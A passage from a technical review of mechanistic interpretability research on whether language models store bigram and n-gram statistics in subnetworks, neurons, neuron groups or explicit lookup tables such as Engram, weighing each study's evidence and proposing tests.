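The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second penalises every weight that the mask keeps. The sigmoid becomes steeper at each step, so after 5,000 to 10,000 steps almost all mask values are close to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

To score a subnetwork, Chang and Bergen computed its surprisal for the actual next token at each position in a sample of web text. They correlated these surprisals with the ones from bigram counts. The best subnetworks scored between 0.961 and 0.987 in four Pythia models (70M to 1B) and three sizes of GPT-2. The full models scored 0.58 to 0.74, because they also use earlier context.

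In every model, the correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million parameters. That is about 12% of the non-embedding parameters in Pythia 160M and about 1.2% in Pythia 1B. Much smaller subnetworks also did well, including one in Pythia 1B that reached a correlation of 0.959 with 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of the non-embedding total.

This score shares some weaknesses with single-token comparisons. It uses only the token that came next, so it can't show whether the rest of each row is right. A correlation of 0.959 also leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained, and common words dominate the sample.

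The first MLP layer held the largest share of the subnetwork's parameters at every stage of training. By the end of training in Pythia 1B, 82% of the subnetwork's parameters were in MLPs and 18% in attention. Within attention, more were in the matrices that determine what a head copies than in those that determine where it copies from. This makes sense because a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

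The full model's predictions are closest to bigrams early in training and later reflect longer sequences, as Michaelov and colleagues found across many models. The subnetwork in Pythia 1B matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. After that, the subnetwork needed more parameters to match them equally well. By Chang and Bergen's estimate, 500,000 parameters gave a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000. They suggest that later training partly reuses these parameters for more precise predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract.

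The subnetworks also reproduce the first layer's rotation of vectors away from the input embeddings and toward the final states in the full model. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the input embeddings and to the final states, and measured the rotation in each map. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer increased the typical rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks showed a similar shift, while random subnetworks of the same size showed much less of it.

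### How much do the trained layers contribute?

A mask over hundreds of millions of weights is so flexible that it might build a bigram predictor out of weights that never stored any bigrams. Chang and Bergen tested for this with several controls, using λ = 0 to get the highest possible correlation.

| What the search could use | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
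| Trained embeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Trained embeddings and trained layers | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Trained embeddings and random layers | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Random embeddings and random layers | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

Random layers worked almost as well as trained ones as long as the embeddings were trained. Chang and Bergen conclude that their search succeeds in large part because of the trained embeddings. In Pythia 1B, the two embedding matrices have about 206 million parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the 1.4-million-parameter subnetwork that relies on them. The embeddings are not enough by themselves, though, since removing all the layers sharply lowers the correlation.

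Chang and Bergen reply that the subnetworks in trained models are still not arbitrary. They point to the rotation in the first layer and to overlap with pruned models from a second search, in which they trained a mask to preserve the model's own predictions instead of bigrams. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork was also in the pruned model, about 15 times more than expected by chance. However, when the pruned models were very small, their predictions were closer to bigrams than to the original model's. Both searches were therefore selecting from the same weights to produce nearly the same predictions, which could explain much of the overlap.

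The paper's strongest evidence comes from ablation. Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger pruned subnetwork, whereas removing random parameters from the same layers had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 Large produced only line breaks.

This shows that the parameters matter, but the damage goes well beyond losing bigrams. A model that had lost only its word-pair statistics should still use the rest of the context. The subnetwork probably also computes information that every later layer needs. The random control matches the number of parameters in each block but not their magnitudes, so part of the contrast could arise because the mask contains unusually large weights.

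A fairer test of storage would repeat the search on random layers with trained embeddings and a strong sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the mask typically keeps about half of all parameters, which is plenty to build a predictor from scratch. If random layers needed far more than 1.4 million parameters to reach 0.959, that would be good evidence that training had stored bigram information in the layers.

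The results also don't show how many neurons are involved, because the mask selects individual weights. A neuron in Pythia 1B has 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights. If all of the subnetwork's MLP parameters were in the first layer, they could fill about 276 neurons completely or be spread over all 8,192 neurons in that layer, at about 138 weights each. Both are far fewer neurons than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so most tokens must share neurons. Counting the selected weights per neuron would show which case is closer to the truth.

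### Why are detectors in many layers?

Voita and colleagues found token detectors throughout much of OPT, with each layer mostly covering new tokens. Chang and Bergen note that their results place the change from current-token to next-token representations much earlier. Both findings can hold because a subnetwork can predict bigrams without including everything in the model that helps predict them. For example, the sparsity penalty will remove a neuron in layer 5 if it duplicates information from the first layer. Chang and Bergen also say that other parts of the model may be able to make the same predictions.

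Token frequency also matters, because a word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens has almost no influence on the mask's average loss, so the search can drop its detector with little increase in that loss. The two studies also used models of different sizes. OPT-66B has more than 60 times as many parameters as the largest model that Chang and Bergen searched, and larger models have more detectors.

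Pythia's design may partly explain why the subnetworks are concentrated in the first MLP. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that this MLP receives only the current token, because attention and the MLP in each Pythia layer work on the same input. Its neurons therefore can't respond to context. But the subnetworks have the same concentration in GPT-2, where attention comes before the MLP, so Pythia's design can't be the whole explanation. Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers may also contribute.

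Later MLPs can store word pairs. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on synthetic text in which a trigger was followed half the time by a token the model could copy from earlier in the text, and half the time by a fixed "noise" token. The full model gave each about 50% probability. Without its second MLP, it gave the copied token 98%, so that MLP stored the pairing of trigger and noise token. The embeddings were random and fixed, so training could not store the pair there.

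Chen and colleagues show a similar effect in Pythia 1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". They applied LASER, a method that keeps only the strongest directions of a weight matrix, to MLP weights. This reduced the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. The preference for "the" depended on many weak directions rather than a few strong ones, which suggests distributed storage. But "the" is the most common word in English, so we can't tell from this example whether those directions encode what follows "in" or a general preference for common words.

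### Recognising a pair with several neurons

Predicting what follows two particular words requires recognising the pair, and there are many more pairs than tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked in Pythia for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. Many individual neurons seemed at first to be almost perfect detectors, but on a wider range of text they also activated on many unrelated phrases.

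Groups of neurons did better than single neurons. In Pythia 1B, the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, although each of the three also responded to other text. Two pairs can share a neuron if their other neurons differ, because only one pair can end at any position. A layer with 8,192 neurons has about 92 billion possible groups of three, many more than the 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens. Overlapping groups would interfere with each other, so the usable number is much smaller, but it can still far exceed the number of neurons.

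The probes show that later layers could read the pair from these three neurons, but not that the model uses the sum or that the neurons promote the words that usually follow "social security".

Some newer models have a separate store for short sequences. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that uses only the last few tokens to look up vectors in a large table. A context-dependent gate then determines how much of them to add. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). Such a model has less need for neurons that recognise fixed pairs. Comparing its neurons with those in a similar model without the table would show how much of this recognition neurons normally do.

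### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

If several neurons produce an effect together, a small group may be a better unit to study than one neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement. The model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". In two of the task's four versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

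They scored neurons with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation (or its difference between two contrasting prompts) by a gradient. RelP treats the model as linear around the given input, so computing the gradient takes only one backward pass. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablated the rest. Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons almost fully preserved the difference in logits between the two verb forms. Ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of the difference. They counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

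In earlier comparisons, neurons looked much less efficient than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this largely to the choice of unit. Many studies had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The task resembles a bigram only when the prompt ends in the subject, as in "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers", because the last word is then enough to choose the verb form. The reported sizes are averages over all four versions, so the number of neurons for these bigram-like prompts alone could be quite different.

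They also traced a circuit for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 high-scoring neurons, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

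Researchers still disagree about how far single neurons can explain a model. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with tests on a Qwen model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

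inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if each neuron has one clear job, a typical prediction still depends on a great many of them.

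### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, published in November, searched for groups without choosing a task in advance. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. At the end of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

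| a · ∂ log p(t) / ∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation and t is the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much log p(t) would change if the activation were zero. They recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than chance would predict. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the network of links into communities, of which they kept those with up to 128 neurons.

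A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in some set of layers. Setting its neurons to zero must change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero must change it little (at most 0.2). Setting both groups to zero together must also have a large effect, which rules out layers that don't matter. All three tests leave intact a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts.

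Communities passed these tests on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%, so chance explains some but not most of the successes. Even a success usually accounts for the MLPs in only some layers.

One community comes close to storing a row of the bigram table. Its six neurons, in six layers, make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The neuron in GPT-2 Large does the reverse, promoting "an" itself. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, which have 86,016 in total, except four always-important ones changed it by only 0.053.

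For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", at 33%. "Crucial" fits the meaning but not the article, so the six neurons adjust the prediction to follow "an", while the rest of the model supplies the meaning.

Shilov and colleagues didn't compare the effect with corpus counts. A group of neurons that had only learned to favour words that start with a vowel letter would raise "university" and lower "hour", while a group that matched the bigram counts for "an" would do the opposite.

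The six neurons are largely redundant. Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of them on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in the six layers still removed. Removing any one of the six left the KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. Removing the two most useful together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

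Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort 5,281 communities by what they do. The largest category, with 42.3% of the communities, concerns words and phrases. Three of its classes correspond to different parts of a bigram table:

| Class | Example | Part of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "take into account" | A single entry for each step |
| One token after a family of triggers | "of" after "ability" or "protection" | One column, several rows |
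| One trigger with several continuations | "of", "for" or "to" after "demand" | One row, several columns |

The match is loose, because many of these communities also depend on context. The community for "each other", for example, raises "each" only where that phrase fits. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, and they report the share of the whole category rather than of each class.

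Neurons that promote one token after a family of triggers are the hardest class to reconcile with the idea of one detector per word, but they make efficient use of a neuron's rank-one table. If "increase" and "rise" both make "in" more likely, one neuron that activates on either word can raise "in" for both, while token detectors would need a neuron for each. Comparing such a neuron with the bigram row for "increase" alone would give a low score, because the neuron supplies only one entry of that row. It would be better to use the column for "in" and check whether the neuron's activation on each trigger rises with the logarithm of p(in | trigger) / p(in).

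## Does a match mean that the model is retrieving a stored statistic?

A neuron's output weights can match a row of bigram counts even if the model never uses the neuron to look that row up. Comparing the weights with corpus counts can show whether they encode the statistic. Showing that the model uses the neuron as a lookup requires evidence that a trigger activates the neuron and that the stored row then contributes to the prediction. No class of neuron in GPT-2, OPT or Pythia has yet passed every test of whether the model uses it this way.

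A match between a model's average predictions and the counts is even weaker evidence. Suppose a model predicts the toy corpus perfectly by using all the preceding text. After "on the" it gives "mat" 100%, and after the other two occurrences of "the" it gives "cat" 100%. The average of the three predictions is 2/3 "cat" and 1/3 "mat". This is exactly the bigram distribution of "the", although the model never makes that prediction at any single position. The same holds for any well-calibrated model, because

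p(b | a) = Σ_c p(c | a) · p(b | c, a)

where c runs over the contexts that can come before the token a. Good prediction is enough to produce the match.

### Three tests for a lookup

The activation test checks whether the trigger alone determines how active the neuron is. It keeps the current token fixed, changes the text before it, and measures how much the activation varies. A neuron that looks up a stored statistic for "weather" should be about equally active when the word appears in a forecast and in a novel.

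The counts test checks whether the neuron's effect matches the counts for its own trigger better than the counts for other triggers of similar frequency.

The removal test is to ablate the neuron and check whether this damages that transition in particular. The words that usually follow "weather" should lose probability in line with their counts. Predictions elsewhere should barely change, which is important to check because an ablation can destroy much more than the model's ability to predict word pairs, as it did with the bigram subnetworks.

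For a neuron in the last layer, the removal test partly repeats the counts test. Apart from normalisation, removing the neuron just subtracts its list from the logits, so the only new information is the size of the effect. The test is more informative for earlier neurons, because later layers can amplify or cancel their output.

The activation test matters most. Any function of the current token is equivalent to a table with one row per token, however the model arrives at it. A neuron whose activation depends only on its trigger is therefore a lookup by definition, and the counts test shows whether it looks up a corpus statistic. If the activation depends on context, the model must compute at least part of the neuron's effect.

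| Neurons | Activation test | Counts test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token detectors | Passed for on or off, untested for strength | A few plausible tokens, full row untested | Untested |
| N-gram detectors | Passed for on or off, untested for strength | Untested | Untested |
| Prediction neurons | Failed in the best-studied cases | Coherent sets, counts untested | Patching shows an effect for "an" |
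| Suppression neurons | Probably failed, since activity depends on whether the set is likely to come next | Coherent sets, counts untested | Untested |
| Token-frequency neurons | Failed, since activity changes on repeated text | Partial match with unigram counts | Passed in part |

Token detectors come closest, but they pass partly because of how researchers selected them. Voita and colleagues required an OPT detector to be active on at least 95% of its trigger's occurrences, regardless of how strongly. Suppose the "weather" neuron has an activation of 0.5 in one text and 3 in another. Both count as active, but with its score of 0.11 for "patterns", and ignoring normalisation, the neuron would make that word 6% more likely in the first text and 39% more likely in the second, relative to a token with a score of 0.

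Every first-layer neuron in Pythia passes the activation test automatically, because the first MLP receives only the current token. Those neurons are therefore the best place to run the other two tests, and Pythia's training text is available for the counts.

The strongest candidate among groups of neurons is a set of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing them has a large and specific effect, but the counts test still needs to be run on them, and nobody has measured how much their activations vary with the rest of the prompt.

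The clearest stored statistic in these models is in the learned shift in GPT-2's final normalisation, not in a neuron. The shift is the same at every position, so it acts like a lookup table with a single row. It passes all three tests, since it also correlates well with token frequency, and removing it moves GPT-2 Small's average prediction much further from the unigram distribution.

### Fixed outputs with changing activations

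Many neurons fall between a lookup and a computation, because their output weights are fixed but their activation depends on context. For example, the German neuron in Pythia 70M has output weights that favour common German tokens, and its activation depends on the language of the text.

Suppose the rest of the model predicts the unigram distribution, and a neuron's output weights equal the shift from that distribution to the bigram distribution of "weather" in the four-word vocabulary. The neuron's activation then determines how far the prediction moves from the unigram distribution.

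| Activation | the | is | forecast | patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 35% | 23% | 16% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% | 69% | 17% |

Only an activation of 1 reproduces the bigram distribution. In a news bulletin, the neuron's activation might be 2, which makes "forecast" much more likely than the counts for "weather" alone would. The weights would still match the corpus perfectly. It seems that such a neuron stores a direction and that the model computes how far to move along it.

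Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes what may be a real case in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. Five neurons there, which Balogh calls the Core, nearly always activate together, and their output weights most favour "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. But one of the five is strongly active on only 11.3% of tokens, often word fragments. So the neurons' outputs resemble a list of common tokens, but their activations depend on the input.

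At those positions the Core supplies 54% of the MLP's output, measured by vector length. Yet setting all five Core neurons to zero raised average perplexity only from 31.79 to 31.86. Perplexity rose by 2.4% where the text was hard to predict and fell by 0.4% where it was easy.

These neurons may be token-frequency neurons. A list of top tokens can't establish that, but restoring the logits along the frequency direction after ablation would. Token lists in this layer also call for caution. Balogh includes neuron 2378 in a pair that suppresses wrong candidates, but Stolfo and colleagues had already identified it as an entropy neuron, which acts mostly through the final normalisation. Its most suppressed tokens may therefore be weak evidence of what it does.

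### How well can n-gram rules imitate a model?

Whole models can look much like lookup tables. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then tried to match each prediction with counts from the same training text.

Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context and can keep a token, drop it, or treat it as a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule keeps all three words and counts what followed that exact phrase. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third treats "tired" as a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one token, and "dog". Seven tokens allow hundreds of different rules. For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first.

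| Rule | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram counts | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest matching sequence, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest ordinary n-gram for each prediction | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest of all rules for each prediction | 78.0% | 65.0% |

A different measure of closeness raises the last row to 79% and 68%, the figures in the paper's abstract.

The first two rows use the same procedure for every prediction. The last two rely on hindsight, because Nguyen needed the model's prediction to know which rule to use. On the children's stories, choosing the n-gram length this way adds 9 points over the longest match, and the extra kinds of rule add another 12.

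A large enough set of rules will match almost any prediction. If ten unrelated rules each agreed with the model 20% of the time, at least one of them would agree in 89% of cases. Real rules overlap, so each extra rule adds less. Nguyen describes the extreme case, in which every token has a rule that gives it all the probability. Some rule would then agree with the model whatever it predicted, so the agreement would be uninformative.

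To guard against this, Nguyen also measured the distance between the full distributions, as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. With all the rules available, the average distance between the closest rule and the model's prediction was 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. The distance fell as more context became available, so the rules capture something about the predictions. But on Wikipedia, an average of 39% of the closest rule's probability would still have to move to other tokens to match the model.

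Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, which seems right. A lookup has to choose a row before it can make a prediction. Choosing the row may be most of the computation in this experiment, and the rules don't explain it. One could test an explanation by training a simple selector to choose a rule from the context alone, then checking how well the chosen rules' predictions match the model's on new text.

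Bigram counts reproduce the model's top prediction in less than a third of cases, so they can supply only part of most predictions.

Nguyen also gave models a single token of context and compared their predictions with the bigram counts. A transformer trained to use only one token of context came much closer to the counts than an ordinary one. The gap should have been small if ordinary training produced an intact bigram table that the model used whenever other context was missing. But an ordinary model hardly ever has to predict from one token during training, so it may handle that input badly even if it has such a table.

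### First-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Unigram neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the first two layers, but early neurons can depend on more than the current token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found many neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that also depend on the surrounding text.

The method uses six attention heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, then divides the scores by their sum so that they add up to one. For these six heads, the sum is fairly stable from text to text, so Gibson treated it as a constant, using its value from one sample text. The heads' combined effect on a neuron is then a weighted sum with one term for each earlier token, and one can calculate from the model's weights how much any word in the vocabulary would raise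 or lower the neuron's input.

Gibson held the current token at "the" and looked for neurons with especially large terms, with a threshold set to select at least 100 of the layer's 3,072. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Colour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its input, while "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

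On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the calculated and actual contributions was 0.95. The approximation was less accurate on the Bible, which has an unusually high density of very common words. The calculated contributions for that text were consistently too low.

The current token was always "the", so these neurons don't work as lookups on the current token. The result doesn't show whether token detectors vary in the same way. Suppose "weather" adds 3 to a detector's input and the surrounding text adds anything from −1 to 1. The activation would range from about 2 to 4, so the neuron would contribute twice as much to the logits in some texts as in others. Repeating the calculation with "weather" in place of "the" would measure this range for a real detector.

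Gibson studied only the inputs to these neurons. Neuron 704 could still match a corpus statistic if its output weights raised each token in line with how much more common that token is in Commonwealth text. That statistic would be keyed to a property of the whole passage, which the model would have to compute first.

### Consensus neurons in GPT-2's last MLP

In the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, Balogh also describes seven consensus neurons, each active on 79% to 91% of tokens. One is more active on "and" or "but" in the middle of a clause, and another on dates, names and currency signs. The number of these neurons active at a position correlates with how confident the model is before this MLP runs. The most likely token has an average probability of 24.9% when all seven are active and 5.7% when none are.

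This suggests that the neurons respond to how predictable the text is. Common tokens could produce the same pattern, since they are often easier to predict. Balogh reports that the relationship remains after controlling for frequency, but doesn't describe the control. The current token could also explain part of the relationship. Positions where all seven neurons are active are mostly punctuation and function words, and positions where none are active include many paragraph breaks and rare word fragments. A neuron could produce this pattern by responding to the current token alone. Holding the token fixed, as Gibson did, would distinguish a response to the token from a response to predictability.

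Balogh then measured how the MLP changes the probability of the correct next token on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Active consensus neurons | Tokens | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

Balogh concludes that the MLP helps when few of the neurons are active and hurts when five or more are. This is hard to accept, because the MLP would then be hurting on 89% of tokens. Training minimises the logarithmic loss, not the average error in probability. If the MLP lowers one correct token from 90% to 86% and raises another from 1% to 3%, the average probability falls by one point, but the average loss also falls, by 0.53. Even with all seven neurons active, the MLP made the correct token the top prediction 7,674 times and displaced it only 3,530 times. The table does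 show that the MLP's effect depends strongly on how certain the prediction already is, which wouldn't be true of a plain lookup.

A separate experiment tested whether the layer's neurons supply answers by themselves. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons without a named role, starting with the largest. The correct token reached the top ten for 18 prompts. The successes include "second" after a prompt ending in "300,000 km per", and "Tor", the start of "Torvalds", after "created by Linus", which are the kind of local associations an n-gram table would contain. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about the capital of France, although the full model ranked it fifth. So this layer may hold some word sequences, but most of the factual answers must reach it from earlier in the network.

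### Do MLPs store associations while attention reasons?

Chen, Bruna and Bietti propose that MLPs tend to learn simple associations such as bigrams, while attention handles reasoning over context. Their main example is the two-layer model described earlier, which stored the pairing of a trigger and a noise token in its second MLP.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. They analyse a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, starting from zero weights. Let α be the share of cases in which the noise token follows the trigger, and N the number of ordinary tokens. After one step of gradient descent, the noise token's lead over the other tokens is about

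η_f · α from the feed-forward layer

η_v · α / N from attention

where η_f and η_v are the two learning rates. With equal rates and the 65 characters of their experiments, the feed-forward layer's signal is 65 times as strong. It receives the trigger directly, whereas untrained attention averages over the whole sequence. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, attention gains more from learning to find the correct one.

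Training tends to put associations in the feed-forward layers, but attention can also store them. When Chen and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers, attention learned both tasks. Its value matrix stored the noise token along a weak direction that low-rank truncation could remove.

Pythia 1B went through similar stages. On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it began to favour "the" after about 10 training steps and began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000. At step 14,000 the name was 2.3 times as likely as "the". Keeping only the strongest directions of some MLP weights raised this ratio to 12.3.

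The same truncation had mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas it should help with reasoning in general if MLPs mainly stored distracting associations. With one worked example in the prompt, truncation raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

The answer also depends on definitions. Chen and colleagues call an association distributional only if it depends on the last token alone, so they count "Dutch" after "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" as reasoning from context. But the prompt doesn't contain this information, so the model must have stored it in its weights. They acknowledge that one might see this as retrieving an association.

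MLP neurons can depend on context too, once attention has brought the information to their position. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large depends on a word several positions back, and a group of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B helps copy names from earlier in the prompt. A more accurate description is probably that attention moves information between positions and MLPs apply learned associations to the information at each position. A bigram is the simplest case, in which only the current token matters.

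### Models with an explicit lookup table

Some models of 2026 have a real n-gram table, which gives a rough idea of what ordinary layers do without one. DeepSeek's Engram module, described earlier, combines the rows it retrieves for the last two and three tokens into one memory vector e. With h as the current state of the residual stream, the module adds approximately

α · W_V e, where α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

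Here σ squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1, d is the width of the stream, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. As *Let the Gate Decide* points out, a retrieved row both influences the gate and supplies the content. The design is a deliberate version of the mixed case, with stored outputs and an activation that depends on context. In the examples DeepSeek's researchers show, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". They chose the gates that showed this pattern most clearly, so the examples don't measure how common it is.

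*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* compares two 27-billion-parameter models that use the same amount of computation per token. Both replace ordinary MLPs with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few at a time. The Engram model has 55 selectable experts per layer, while the other has 72, and it uses the saved parameters for the table.

With the logit lens, the Engram model's intermediate predictions were closer to its final ones than the ordinary model's were, especially in the first blocks. The researchers also compared the two models' internal states at the ends of names and found that layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary one. They conclude that the early layers of an ordinary model take several steps to assemble familiar phrases, which the table can supply at once.

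The Engram model was also better at finding information in long texts. On a test of retrieving several hidden items, it scored 97.0 against 84.2, even when the researchers compared versions with the same loss before long-context training. They suggest that the table frees attention to handle distant context.

With the table switched off, the trained model kept only 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual questions, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The rest of the network was trained with the table's output, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The comparisons also cover whole layers, so they don't show whether a model with a table develops fewer token detectors.

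A single table worked best at layer 2, after one round of attention. Layer 1 was worse, apparently because the gate there had too little context to determine whether the retrieved row was relevant. Even a model with a literal lookup table benefits from computing when to use it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) adopts the same kind of gate for its n-gram vectors. *Lngram* (2026) goes further by having the model compute the table address from its hidden state.

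An n-gram table doesn't always help a model. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, that learned to keep the gates of their n-gram memory almost closed, so removing the memory made almost no difference. The report attributes this redundancy to two earlier layers, which already combine up to four neighbouring tokens before the memory enters. A network can evidently compute much of what a table would give it. Training also limits what a table can hold. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) notes that most rows receive very few updates and stay near their starting values, because most tokens and n-grams are rare.

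An experiment on image generation shows how the removal test can mislead. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) trained one model with a normal Engram table and another with a table of fixed random numbers. They scored 2.43 and 2.53 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better. Shutting off the whole module in a trained model raised FID to 115, even though learning the table's contents had made little difference.

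Language may differ, but the same thing could happen with token detectors. A random vector that always appears with the same input is still a usable label, and later layers can learn to use it. Removing a "weather" detector might damage the prediction of "forecast" because later layers use the neuron to recognise "weather", even if its own output weights contain no information about what comes next. Separating the direct and indirect effects of the ablation would show whether the damage comes from the neuron's own output weights or from later layers that depend on it.

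Engram's table contains learned vectors rather than counts. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, gave language models the counts themselves. Their table lists the most frequent next tokens after each stored sequence. The model looks up the current sequence, multiplies each listed token's unembedding vector by its score, and adds the sum to the input embedding. With bigram counts from the toy corpus, the addition after "the" would be

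2/3 · u_cat + 1/3 · u_mat

where u_cat and u_mat are the two unembedding vectors. The real table covers sequences of up to six tokens, counted over the whole training corpus, and takes up as much as 797 GB.

Ordinary transformers with up to a billion parameters needed 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss. So an ordinary model seems to use a lot of computation to reproduce these statistics or make up for their absence. Adding the counts at the input helped more than mixing them into the final prediction, which suggests that models gain most when later layers can adjust the counts to the context. Magnusson and colleagues don't analyse those layers, so we can't trace the reduction in computation to particular neurons.

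Their design allows a clean test of retrieval because researchers can change the stored statistics without changing the model. Mixing in counts from mathematical, medical or legal text, with a weight of 25%, lowered the loss on tasks in each field without further training. Researchers could try something similar with a token detector by replacing the output weights of a "weather" neuron with those of a "school" neuron, rescaled to the same length, and checking whether "district" becomes more likely after "weather". If it did, the output weights would be supplying the next words directly.
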